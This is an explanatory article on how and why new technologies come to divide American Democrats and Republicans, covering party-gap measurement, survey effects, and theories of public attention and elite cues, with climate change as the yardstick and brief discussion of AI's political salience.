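# Do new technologies divide the political parties? Nuclear power, genetically modified food, the internet and AI

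## What it means for a technology to divide the parties

Supporters of the two main American parties, the Democrats and the Republicans, disagree a great deal about some technologies and hardly at all about others. Pollsters measure this disagreement by the party gap, which is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who hold a given view. If 70% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans want more wind farms, the party gap on wind farms is 15 points. A technology divides the parties when these gaps become wide and stay wide. There is no agreed threshold for a wide gap, so the practical test is to compare it with the gap on a clearly partisan issue, and climate change is the obvious choice.

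### Gaps, sorting and polarisation

A national figure can completely hide a party gap. If two parties are the same size, and over a few years support for a new technology rises from 50 to 80 percent among Democrats and falls from 50 to 20 percent among Republicans, overall support is still 50 percent.

| | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | National support | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
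| Before | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 0 points |
| After | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% | 60 points |

National support for a technology can stay the same while the parties move apart. If the parties are of equal size, national support N is the average of Democratic support D and Republican support R. The gap G is D − R, so D = N + G/2 and R = N − G/2. Because both shares must lie between 0% and 100%, the gap can be as large as 100 points when N is 50%, but no larger than 20 points when N is 90%. A gap of zero can mean that the parties agree or that each is split down the middle. Political scientists call an issue cross-cutting when it divides each party internally instead of dividing one party from the other.

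Something close to the worked example happened in the autumn of 1997, when the American press covered global warming heavily before the Kyoto climate conference. *American Opinion on Global Warming*, an article in the magazine Resources by Jon Krosnick, Penny Visser and Allyson Holbrook, compares telephone surveys they commissioned before and after the coverage. The share of all adults who thought the world had been warming went from 77% to 79%. Among strong Democrats it rose from 72% to 86%, and among strong Republicans from 68% to 69%, so the gap between them grew from 4 points to 17. Each figure is rough because strong partisans were only part of samples of about 700 people, but the gap widened on all four questions that the researchers broke down by party.

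The parties can move from 50–50 to 80–20 in several ways. Thirty Democratic opponents and thirty Republican supporters could change their minds, or the same sixty people could keep their opinions and swap parties, and the table would look the same. Over decades, young voters whose views match their party more closely can also replace older ones, even if nobody changes their views or party. All of these are forms of sorting, in which people's views come to line up with their party, whether or not anyone's view becomes more extreme. The political scientist Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, reads the research as showing that people more often change their position than their party, with abortion as a possible exception.

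Issue polarisation means that the parties' supporters move apart on an issue, which widens the party gap. Fiorina uses "polarisation" more strictly, for a public whose middle moves to the extremes. His example starts with 100 Democrats, of whom 70 are liberals and 30 conservatives, 100 moderate independents, and 100 Republicans, of whom 30 are liberals and 70 conservatives. If the moderates all become liberals or conservatives without changing the mix within either party, the middle disappears, but the party gap remains 40 points because 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans are still liberals. If instead the moderates remain moderate and the parties sort, with all the liberals in one and all the conservatives in the other, the gap rises to 100 points although opinion in the country as a whole has not changed. The party gap is therefore useful for detecting sorting but can miss a disappearing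 middle.

Fiorina thinks that most of the change in the American public has been sorting. Alan Abramowitz disputes this in *America's Polarized Public* (2013), a reply to Fiorina in The American Interest. He calls sorting and polarization "two sides of the same phenomenon" and argues that party and policy views have become more closely tied among most of the public, not just a few activists. The dispute is partly about what to call the change, since both accept that views and party now go together more closely. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) add in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* that the partisans who have moved apart have done so across whole policy domains rather than one issue at a time. This matters for new technologies because people may place them in a domain where they have already taken sides.

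Affective polarisation is growing dislike between the parties' supporters, whatever they think about issues. In a 2023 Gallup survey cited in Resources for the Future's *Partisan Views*, 93% of Democrats viewed the Republican Party unfavourably and 95% of Republicans viewed the Democratic Party unfavourably. Mason (2015) argues that sorting has increased this hostility more than it has made people's positions more extreme, so the electorate agrees on a good deal but still does not get along. In the formal model in *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025), if people dislike a group more the more it differs from them, dislike must rise when views spread apart around the party boundary, but it can also rise for other reasons. In an experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a condition built around agreement from the other party lowered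 affective polarisation by 4.8 points and the perceived distance between the parties by 10.6, but polarisation in people's own attitudes fell by only 0.7, too little to distinguish from no change.

Salience is how much attention the public and the press give an issue, and how much it weighs in people's votes. A wide gap between the parties may matter little to a politician if nobody votes on the issue. Pollsters often measure salience by asking people to name the most important issue facing the country, but *Emotional Reactions and the Pulse of Public Opinion* (2010) notes that the answers mix up how important an issue is with how much of a problem it currently is. Someone who cares about the economy above everything may not name it in a good year. George Mason University and Yale instead ask voters whether global warming will be "very important" to their vote. In autumn 2025, 65% of liberal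 Democrats and 4% of conservative Republicans said yes, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*, so salience can also differ by party.

### Liking, using, fearing and regulating

The parties can differ over whether they like a technology, use it, fear it or want the government to regulate it, and a gap on one of these need not mean a gap on the others. Use is probably the weakest guide to opinion, because a household takes electricity from whatever power stations feed the grid, and a shopper may eat an ingredient without knowing it is there. People who fear a technology may also disagree about regulating it. Suppose 60% of each party fear it, but the worried Democrats want a federal agency to police it and the worried Republicans distrust federal agencies. The party gap is then zero on fear and large on regulation.

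The size of the gap between the parties can depend on the question, as polling on climate change shows. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. In that survey, 68% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said climate change is doing people in the United States a great deal or quite a bit of harm, a gap of 46 points. The gap was 56 points on whether the federal government is doing too little (87% and 31%). It was 38 points on taking part in international efforts, which 54% of Republicans favoured, more than twice the share who saw serious harm.

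Pew then took only the people who saw at least some harm and asked who could do a lot about it. In that group, 80% of Democrats picked the federal government, compared with 48% of Republicans, so the parties disagreed about the government's role even among people who shared some of the worry. The two parties largely agreed, though, that new technology was not very likely to solve most of the problem.

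### How a survey widens or narrows a gap

The wording of a question can change the gap between the parties by more than 16 points. *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) reports a 2009 experiment with 2,267 members of an online panel. Each person was randomly assigned a question about either whether the world's temperature had been rising, which it called "global warming", or whether it had been changing, which it called "climate change". Democrats believed in the phenomenon at nearly the same rate under both names, 86.9% for global warming and 86.4% for climate change, while 44.0% of Republicans believed in global warming and 60.2% in climate change. The party gap was therefore 42.9 points under the first name and 26.2 under the second. The panel did not represent the whole country, so neither gap is a national estimate, but because the versions were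 assigned at random, the wording probably caused the difference between them. Names for new technologies are often still unsettled, so the choice of name could affect party gaps there too.

The answers a survey offers can also affect the gap it finds between the parties. In March 2026 Pew and Gallup, the other large source of American trend data, both asked what is warming the Earth. Pew surveyed people mostly online and offered three statements (mostly human activity, mostly natural patterns, no solid evidence of warming) and a "not sure" option, according to Branch (2026), *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*. Gallup surveyed people by telephone and offered two causes, and 3% had no opinion, according to *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup* (2026), a summary by NCSE, an American science-education group. In Gallup's poll, 90% of Democrats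 and 28% of Republicans chose human activity, a gap of 62 points. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), the figures are 75% and 21%, a gap of 54 points.

Part of the difference probably comes from the 13% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans who told Pew they were unsure. Without them, Pew's shares become 86% and 26%, a gap of 60 points. Uncertain people can distort trends as well. Fiorina's *Has the American Public Polarized?* cites a long-running academic election survey in which the share of moderates fell by about 8 points over four decades. Analysts usually count "don't know" answers as "moderate", and most of the fall came from fewer people saying "don't know".

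Part of a measured gap between the parties comes from people cheering for their own side instead of saying what they believe. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) paid people small sums for answering politically loaded factual questions correctly or admitting that they did not know, and the gap shrank sharply. Roush and Sood (2022), in *A Gap in Our Understanding?*, collected 187 such questions from 47 surveys. They found an average gap of only six and a half points and traced many of the larger gaps to vague answer options that people could interpret as they liked. Whether a technology is good is a matter of opinion, so researchers cannot pay for correct answers, and it is much harder to establish how much of the gap is cheering.

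Polls also differ in whom they count as a Democrat or a Republican. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) reports that 27% of adults in 2025 called themselves Democrats, 27% Republicans and 45% independents. The independents included 20% of adults who leaned Democratic and 15% who leaned Republican. A poll that counts only people who name a party therefore covers 54% of adults, while one that adds leaners, as Pew does, covers 89%. Leaners differ from people who name a party. *Why Americans Identify as Republicans and Democrats* (Shepard, 2026) finds that opposition to the other party's policies motivates leaners more than support for the policies of the party they lean towards.

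Leaners can also differ a good deal from committed partisans. Clement (2026), in *Independents aren't just undercover partisans after all*, cites a July 2026 poll in which 81% of Republicans and 52% of Republican leaners approved of President Trump's performance. Combining the two groups in Gallup's proportions lowers approval on the Republican side to about 71%. Adding leaners will therefore often narrow a gap, though not always by much. When Roush and Sood dropped them from their factual questions, the average gap hardly changed. The practical rule is to compare gaps over time only within one pollster's series, with the same question and the same definition of a party.

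### Climate change as the yardstick

Gallup's climate questions come close to meeting that rule. The figures for 1997 and 2008 below come from Dunlap (2008), in *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows*, and those for 2001 and 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| View | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 1997 | 46% | 47% | 1 point |
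| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 points |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |
| Human activity is the main cause of warming | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| | 2008 | 73% | 42% | 31 points |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 points |

In 1997 Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that global warming had begun, with Republicans, if anything, a point ahead. The parties' leaders took opposing sides, and their supporters are now more than 50 points apart. The national figure does not show the later part of this split. Gallup (2008) found that 61% of all Americans said the effects had begun, and the figure was 61% again in 2026, although the party gap had grown by 19 points.

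Even when the parties are fully divided on an issue, members of the same party can disagree. In the Pew survey, 48% of Republicans under 30 said that the federal government was doing too little about climate change, against 21% of those aged 50 and over. Climate change is a useful yardstick because the gaps between the parties run from about 40 to about 60 points on question after question, and have lasted. A 10-point gap on a single question about a new technology falls far short of that.

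### Why the evidence is mostly American

The party gap suits the United States because two parties cover nearly everyone, so subtracting one party's figure from the other's describes the split. American pollsters have also repeated the same questions for decades. Many European democracies elect parliaments by proportional representation and have several parties, so a researcher there must first decide which ones to compare. Comparisons between countries tend to need another kind of measure. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024), for example, gauges how far a population's answers cluster at opposite ends of a scale, and applies this to attitudes towards compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Other countries are most useful for checking an explanation that seems to fit the American record too well.

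There are four competing explanations for why some technologies come to divide the parties as climate change has. The proposed causes are public attention, the signals that party leaders send, people's identities and values, and economic interests. Nuclear power, genetically modified food and the internet are good tests of these explanations because, unlike artificial intelligence, they have been around long enough to show whether they divide the parties.

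## The view that public attention itself divides the parties

The simplest of the four explanations is that any issue that becomes prominent enough in a two-party system will become partisan, almost regardless of what it is about. On this view, a technology stays out of party politics only while few people care about it. Once it becomes a regular subject of national news and election campaigns, the parties take opposite sides.

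### How attention could become a party gap

While a technology is obscure, the people who deal with it are mostly engineers, companies, regulators and a few legislators on the relevant committees. Other politicians have little reason to take a position, because no votes depend on it. Once the public starts paying attention, politicians can win votes, donations and airtime by talking about the technology, and reporters start asking the silent ones what they think.

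Once a prominent member of one party has taken a position, politicians in the other party have a reason to object. Agreeing gives voters no reason to prefer them, and if the policy works, the people who proposed it get the credit. Rivals have the strongest reason to object when there are only two parties. Suppose a popular law moves 2% of voters to the governing party. A single opposition party loses all of them and falls 4 points further behind. If four opposition parties share the loss equally, each falls only 2.5 points further behind, and any of them may hope to join the next coalition government. Supporters of the objecting party learn its position from the news, and many adopt it.

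The argument does not imply which party will take which side. That could depend on chance, such as which party holds the presidency when the issue becomes prominent.

The 1997 surveys on global warming fit this account, since the party gap widened after heavy press coverage. But the coverage coincided with President Clinton's campaign for a climate treaty, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of attention from the effect of hearing a Democratic president take a side.

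Part of the theory comes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) that a modern society has billions of potential conflicts but only a few become significant. Anyone who joins a fight changes the balance of forces, whatever they do. The losing side in a private dispute therefore has a reason to bring in more people, usually by appealing to the government. Schattschneider called this the "socialization of conflict". For example, residents who cannot stop a company from building a plant nearby will go to the newspapers and then to their legislators, while the company would rather settle quietly.

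This explains why disputes spread, but not why they spread along party lines. Schattschneider's argument that conflicts compete with each other helps explain that. People can take part in only a few conflicts at once, and an intense conflict displaces weaker ones that would split the people on either side of it. A dispute over technology that splits both parties in half sets party members against colleagues whose help they need at the next election. Party leaders then have a reason either to keep the technology off the agenda or to redefine the dispute so that it divides them from the other party. Schattschneider did not think this outcome was automatic, though. A new conflict could also displace the old one, and he thought politicians had real choices about which conflicts to promote.

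### Issue evolution and the example of race

Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, studied how racial desegregation came to divide the parties between 1945 and 1980. They used records of how each member of Congress voted and 15 surveys of the public. They use the term "issue evolution" for when an issue rises from obscurity and lastingly changes what the parties disagree about. In their model, politicians move apart first. Voters then notice that the parties differ, and those who care about the issue come to like one party more and the other less. The views of ordinary Democrats and Republicans separate only after that.

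In 1945 Republicans in Congress were the more liberal party on race, because so many Democrats were southerners. The Senate began to change in 1959, after liberal Democrats replaced many racially liberal northern Republicans in the 1958 elections. The public did not notice at first. When a 1960 survey asked which party was more likely to ensure fair treatment for black Americans in jobs and housing, 22.7% said the Democrats, 21.3% said the Republicans and 55.9% saw no difference. The first notable sign of sorting among voters came in 1963, when the Kennedy administration took up the civil rights movement's programme.

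The gap between the parties' supporters kept growing through the 1970s, after public attention to race had faded. Carmines and Stimson attribute this largely to the replacement of older voters by younger ones, who chose their party knowing where it stood. Attention may therefore be needed to create a gap but not to maintain it.

The researchers have stronger statistical evidence for the order of events than for the size of the effect. Changes in the Senate predicted changes among voters four years later, leaving 11% less variation unexplained than a model that used only the voters' own past. Adding the House of Representatives raised this to 34%. But the surveys came every two years at best, so the researchers filled in many years from people's recollections or by assuming that nothing had changed. When they used only the 13 observations that needed no filling in, the Senate votes explained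 12% of the variation, and the estimated effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Carmines and Stimson also chose race because it was the issue most likely to show the pattern. They say that most issues lie dormant, and that even when an issue noticeably divides voters, its link with party often fades quickly. They compare the process to natural selection. Politicians send out many signals, voters ignore most of them, and nobody can tell in advance which will catch on. In this model, public attention is necessary for a lasting split but does not guarantee one.

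### What happens when a president takes up an issue

Frances Lee, who studies Congress, has the best evidence that prominence can divide politicians who had no earlier disagreement. In *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), a study of Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, she argues that because the president is the most visible leader of a party, a president's success helps that party's senators, while the other party's senators gain little and may lose. Senators in the other party therefore have a reason to oppose a proposal they might have accepted from somebody else. Her book *Beyond Ideology* distinguishes this "teamsmanship" from ideological disagreement.

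To separate the two, Lee looked at issues on which liberals and conservatives had no clear opposing positions. According to Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010), 39% of Senate votes on such issues split along party lines, and the figure rose to 56% when the president took a position.

Mother Jones points out that the causation could also run the other way, with growing polarisation forcing presidents to take sides more often. A president's speech also puts a technology in the news and ties it to a party, whereas an industrial accident or a scientific discovery can draw attention to it without that tie. Lee's result therefore supports the explanation based on party leaders at least as well as the one based on attention.

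Presidents also account for little of the general rise in partisanship. Their initiatives grew from about 15% of Senate votes in the early 1980s to about 25% by 2010. If each additional initiative were 17 points more likely to split the parties, this growth would add less than 2 points to the overall share of party-line votes. The actual rise has been far larger. According to Roll Call's *Vote studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026), a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other on 85.3% of roll calls in 2025. The previous record was 74.6%, in 2023. When so many votes split the parties, a party-line vote on a technology bill is weak evidence that the technology itself is divisive.

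### Laws that pass when nobody is watching

If attention divides politicians, they should find it easier to agree when the public isn't watching. Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, and Simon Bazelon made this argument in 2021 in *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress*. They claim that Congress passes bipartisan laws because the public is not paying attention. On a famous issue, a member who votes with the other party's president gives that president a victory and may face a challenger for their own party's nomination. On an obscure issue, members can claim credit for a law without anyone counting it as a win for the other side.

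Their examples include a rewrite of federal school policy, a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics and a crackdown on money laundering. The most relevant is from the end of 2020, when Congress, under President Trump, approved $35 billion for clean energy research and development, along with cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Climate change was already one of the most partisan subjects, but few people thought of this as a climate bill. Senators who fought over the climate label could apparently still support the substance of the policy.

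The examples are suggestive, but Yglesias and Bazelon picked them to illustrate the theory. Reporters prefer to cover fights, so a bill may be obscure because the parties agree on it. Some prominent bills also pass with support from both parties. In June 2021 the post described a heavily covered dispute between President Biden and Republicans over his infrastructure plan. That November an infrastructure law passed with Republican votes in both chambers, even though the president had championed it and the press had covered it closely.

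Some participants in internet forums on AI safety have applied the same reasoning to AI. One argues that AI safety bills have support from both parties for now, but that the subject will become partisan by 2028 if the technology keeps advancing, because far more people will be paying attention. This participant blames the American political system, especially primaries and the lack of coalition governments, and argues that advocates would have changed little by choosing their allies or words more carefully. Others disagree, and say that advocates made their own position worse by siding with the Democrats.

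Public attention to AI has grown. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, a 2026 interview with the policy analyst Anton Leicht, describes protests against data centres across the country and much greater public interest than six months earlier. But in *Seductive Salience*, Leicht doubts the common assumption that AI will become an issue in its own right, on a par with the cost of living or abortion.

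Some experimental evidence also counts against the forum argument. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports a study that presented people in several countries with competing political accounts of how AI and automation will affect the economy. The accounts moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less willing to take political action and less likely to support the most extreme petitions. A single exposure in a survey is much weaker than years of party conflict, so the experiment cannot rule out a later split, but it does count against the idea that making AI political is enough to polarise people straight away. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which draws on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that whether politicians can use AI for partisan gain will depend on who people think wins and loses from it.

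### Prominent issues that do not divide the parties

The main objection to the attention view is that some prominent issues do not split along party lines. Foreign policy is the usual example. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council finds that the parties often vote together on important foreign policy questions, sometimes against the president. Research discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Why foreign policy is still bipartisan* also finds that Congress is far less polarised on foreign policy than on domestic policy, although final votes show some partisanship. A technology can follow this pattern too. In 2024, after a great deal of publicity, large majorities of both parties voted to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app.

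Major domestic laws are also less partisan than the attention view implies. Curry and Lee's *Non-Party Government* examines the votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2016, and separately on the landmark laws, and finds that recent laws passed with coalitions nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s. The University of Maryland's summary of the same research, *Majority party rules maybe not*, reports that majority parties enacted only 10 of their 254 policy priorities, or 4%, without the minority's support.

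Defenders of the attention view can reply that laws are a biased sample of issues. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so a majority party usually has to win over some opponents. When an issue is both prominent and partisan, usually no law passes. Gun control and the minimum wage, which Yglesias and Bazelon list as examples of gridlock, therefore barely appear in a count of enacted laws. This is a good reply to Curry and Lee's evidence, but it works less well for foreign policy, where the evidence includes how members voted on important questions, not just which laws passed. Defenders then have to argue that most voters pay little attention to foreign affairs. That may be true, but if "prominent" comes to mean "what the parties are fighting about", no evidence could count against the theory.

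Public attention also need not divide the parties, because politicians can distinguish themselves from their rivals without taking the opposite position. Both parties want low inflation, for example, and each says it would be better at achieving it. Political scientists use the term "issue ownership" for a lasting public belief that one party handles an issue better. Such an issue can decide elections even while supporters of both parties want nearly the same thing.

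### What the view predicts for a technology

To test the view fairly, researchers have to measure attention separately from party conflict, for example by counting news stories or asking people how much they have heard about a technology. They also need a time limit, or defenders of the view can always say that the split is still to come. On race, voters split by party about four years after the Senate did, so ten years in the national news should be long enough.

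If attention is enough to divide the parties, a technology that stays prominent for a decade should end up with a wide party gap, or at least one clearly growing towards the 40 to 60 points found on climate change. A gap that stays below about 10 points would refute this. A party gap that was already wide before most people had heard of the technology would refute the weaker claim that attention is necessary. Both claims allow a gap to outlast the attention, as it did on race in the 1970s.

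If this view is right, attention should also rise before politicians take opposing sides, and politicians should divide before their supporters do. If supporters divide first, the proposed mechanism is wrong even if a gap appears. Technologies that receive similar amounts of attention for similar lengths of time should end up with similar gaps between the parties. If they do not, something other than attention must account for the difference.

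## The view that party leaders decide

The second explanation is that a technology divides the parties when their leaders take opposite sides on it. Party leaders, whom political scientists usually call elites, are elected politicians, candidates and the prominent commentators a party's supporters follow. A party cue is a signal from these leaders about which side of an issue their supporters belong on, such as a news report that most Republicans in Congress oppose a bill. Few people have the time or training to judge a reactor design, so many rely on the judgement of politicians they already trust.

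### How messages become opinions

The political scientist John Zaller gave this view its standard form in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He doubted that most people have a settled opinion on each issue. He argued that they hold a mixture of "considerations", reasons that might move them to either side, and that many people hold considerations on both sides. Researchers call his model RAS after its three steps (receive, accept, sample).

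People first receive messages, and those who follow politics closely receive more of them. Let A be a person's political awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let N be the number of messages in circulation. In a simplified form:

messages received = A × N

People then accept or reject what they have received. They resist messages that clash with their loyalties, but only if they know enough to notice the clash, and a party cue gives them that knowledge. Suppose people accept everything from their own side. Then:

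share of the other side's messages accepted = 1 − A

Finally, a pollster calls, and people answer from whatever comes to mind. If someone holds F considerations in favour and O against, all equally easy to recall, then:

chance of answering "in favour" = F ÷ (F + O)

Zaller's own equations for the first two steps are curves fitted to survey data, but the logic is the same. One consequence is that moderately attentive people are the easiest for the other side to persuade. A person accepts A × (1 − A) × N of the other side's messages, a number that is largest when A is one half. Inattentive people miss most of these messages, and very attentive people reject most of them.

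### The same public with united and divided leaders

Suppose everyone starts with 8 considerations in favour of a new technology and 8 against, so each person has a 50% chance of supporting it. Half of each party's supporters are attentive (A = 0.8) and half are inattentive (A = 0.2). Over the next year, party leaders put out 50 messages about the technology.

If the leaders of both parties like the technology, all 50 messages are favourable and none clashes with anyone's party loyalty. Attentive people receive 40 and accept them all, which gives them 48 considerations in favour and 8 against. Inattentive people receive 10 and end up with 18 in favour and 8 against. Support rises in both groups, and party makes no difference.

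Now suppose that Democratic leaders put out 25 messages in favour and Republican leaders put out 25 against. An attentive Democrat receives 20 of each, accepts all 20 favourable ones but only 4 hostile ones, and ends with 28 considerations in favour and 12 against. An inattentive Democrat receives 5 of each, accepts all 5 favourable ones and 4 hostile ones, and ends with 13 in favour and 12 against. For Republicans, the numbers in favour and against are reversed.

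| | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders agree, attentive people | 86% | 86% | 0 points |
| Leaders agree, inattentive people | 69% | 69% | 0 points |
| Leaders disagree, attentive people | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Leaders disagree, inattentive people | 52% | 48% | 4 points |

The leaders put out 50 messages in both cases, so the number of messages cannot explain the difference. When the leaders disagree, support is 61% among all Democrats and 39% among all Republicans, a gap of 22 points.

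Awareness matters so much because attentive people both hear more messages and filter more of them by party. If each party's leaders send n messages and each person starts with s considerations on each side, the gap between the parties is A²n ÷ (2s + A(2 − A)n), where A is awareness. A is squared in the numerator because of these two effects. If the 50 conflicting messages carried no party labels, nobody could filter them, everyone would accept arguments from both sides, and the gap would be zero.

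American survey data on attentive people fit this view. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) used a 2008 internet survey of registered voters to plot party gaps on eight issues, from taxes to handguns. The partisan pattern was strongest among the best informed. In the best-informed quarter, 63% of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq also favoured government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. No obvious principle connects the two questions, which suggests that people picked up both answers from the same leaders. But Zaller concedes that a single survey cannot rule out that well-informed people reach similar conclusions by reasoning from their own values.

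A Canadian test contradicted part of the model. Canada's 1988 election was fought mainly over a proposed free trade agreement with the United States, which the governing Conservatives supported and the two main opposition parties opposed. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, analysed interviews with 3,609 voters over the 47 days of the campaign. The results supported the reception step, since 65% of the most aware third knew where the parties stood on closer ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. The acceptance step was not supported because, among voters who knew the parties' positions, loyalties and prior views strongly predicted opinion on the agreement, but no more strongly for the most aware than for the least.

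Zaller's model allows for this in part. When a dispute is prominent and familiar enough, even inattentive people can tell which side is theirs. But free trade was also technical and new to many voters, and Dobrzynska and Blais complain that a researcher can always label an issue "familiar" afterwards to fit the result. It is safer to conclude that people follow their side's leaders once they know the leaders' position, and that attentive people usually learn it first.

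### Voters who adopt their candidate's policy

Suppose a survey finds that people who support a candidate also support the candidate's plan for nuclear power. They may have chosen the candidate because of the plan, or come to support the plan because of the candidate. Researchers cannot tell which from a single survey, but they can by interviewing the same people repeatedly. If policy drives votes, people who liked the plan at the start should become more likely to support the candidate as the campaign publicises it. If voters follow candidates, people who already liked the candidate should become more likely to support the plan.

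The political scientist Gabriel Lenz made this comparison across several campaigns in his book *Follow the Leader?* (2012). One case is the 2000 presidential election, when George W. Bush's proposal to let workers invest part of their Social Security taxes became a major campaign issue. Lenz found that voters who learned the candidates' positions mostly changed their view of the policy rather than their choice of candidate. In a summary published by YouGov, *Informed Voters Should See Psychiatrists* (2012), he writes that voters usually choose a candidate for some other reason, such as the state of the economy, and then adopt that candidate's positions.

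A field experiment supports him. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Broockman worked with state legislators who wrote to their constituents, and randomly varied whether a letter stated the legislator's position on an issue and how fully it justified that position. In a later telephone survey that appeared unrelated, constituents had often moved towards the legislator's view, even when the letter gave little reason for it. They did not think worse of legislators for taking positions they had previously opposed. Kuipers summarises the study in *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.*

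Zaller calls Lenz's work perhaps the most "ironclad" evidence that presidents and presidential candidates can lead their supporters on major issues. He also sees an awkward implication for his own theory. If voters give little weight to the opinions they have borrowed, "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." Borrowed opinions would be one reason a wide gap between the parties need not lose any politician an election.

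### Experiments with party cues

Party leaders also affect how much weight people give to arguments. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, ran experiments on oil drilling and on a bill to give some young immigrants legal status. Participants read arguments for and against a proposal, each of which was either strong or weak. Some read nothing about the parties. Others read that the parties were on opposite sides, and were either fairly close together or far apart.

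When participants had no information about the parties, or read that the parties disagreed but were not far apart, they moved towards the side with the stronger argument, whatever their own party. When they read that the parties were far apart, they sided with their own party even if it had the weaker argument, and they felt more confident in their opinion. This could make a split over a technology hard to reverse, because good evidence would be much less persuasive once people knew the parties were far apart.

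Results from more recent experiments differ on how strong cues are. Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, described an invented trade agreement with Britain to 964 Americans from a volunteer panel. One group of about 140 read only the description. Six other groups also read that most members of Congress from one party, or from both, supported or opposed it.

| Cue | Change in support for the agreement |
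|---|---|
| Own party opposes | Down 22 points |
| Both parties oppose | Down 15 points |
| Other party supports | Down 10 points |
| Own party supports, both support, or other party opposes | No detectable change |

Only cues that should make people more hostile had an effect. About 80% of participants supported the agreement, which left little room for favourable cues to raise support, but the same pattern appeared on questions where initial support was lower. Ma and Miles suggest that unfavourable cues make people worry about who will lose from trade. In a follow-up experiment, equivalent cues had no significant effect on views of tax and youth employment policies, so the result may not apply to a technology. If it does, a party's leaders would open a wider gap by opposing the technology than by supporting it. In the trade experiment, leaders' opposition lowered support among their own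 party's supporters by 22 points, while their support lowered it among the other party's supporters by 10.

Cues in ordinary news seem to be much weaker. Skytte, in *The Effect of Real-News Party Cues* (2025), showed 70 real articles about political proposals, with or without their party cues, to representative samples totalling 12,177 Americans. The effects on policy opinions were mostly modest. An invented policy gives participants almost nothing to go on except the party cue, while a real article describes the proposal and its critics. Some readers may also have known the parties' positions without the cues. The cues in one article probably change few people's opinions, but the experiment did not measure the effect of years of consistent cues.

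### How leaders split the public on climate change

Climate change is the main real-world case for the leadership view. If Zaller is right, the effect of following the news should depend on what leaders are saying in it. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found this pattern. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. Later, exposure to political news became perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubt. Attention to the news alone cannot explain this reversal.

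Tesler also compared countries and found that the United States was the only one where greater interest in politics significantly predicted both more doubt about human-caused warming among conservatives and more belief in it among liberals. Scientific findings about the climate are the same everywhere, so the difference probably comes from domestic politics. His national survey experiment indicated that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it.

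Evolution gave the opposite result. Conservatives who followed political news were no more likely to doubt evolution than those who did not, and a growing consensus in Congress would not have reduced the doubts. Scientists overwhelmingly agree on both subjects, but many people learn what to think about evolution at home or in church. Leaders therefore seem to have the most influence on questions that people have not already been taught about. Most new technologies raise questions of this kind at first, although some touch on older moral beliefs.

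Republican leaders may not have been the main cause of Republican doubt about climate change. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 polls into yearly measures of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly measures from 2001. They then used software to measure how often party leaders' views appeared in news coverage. Scepticism, including among Republican supporters, moved with these cues, especially those from Democrats. They call this a backlash, in which Republicans heard Democrats championing the climate cause and moved away from it. Because scepticism and cues could share another cause, they also ran a cue experiment with 3,000 Americans, and its results also pointed to the importance of cues from the other party.

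This fits Ma and Miles's finding that people's support for a trade deal fell when the other party backed it. It also suggests that when the party gap widened in the autumn of 1997, President Clinton's campaign for a climate treaty may have put Republicans off as well as winning Democrats over. A party can apparently help to divide the public over a technology by adopting it as a cause.

Gallup's climate questions show that the split has lasted, and *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) offers a reason. It describes climate change as having gone from a "hard" issue, which seemed to require technical expertise, to an "easy" one, on which people have familiar and stable reactions. People can now take a position based on their party without understanding the science.

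### Policy content and parallel persuasion

Voters respond to the content of a policy as well as to their party's position on it. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock reported two experiments that varied what participants learned about a policy and about the parties' positions on it. When people had real information about the policy, it affected their attitudes at least as much as the parties' positions did. Bullock adds that people rarely have such information in everyday life.

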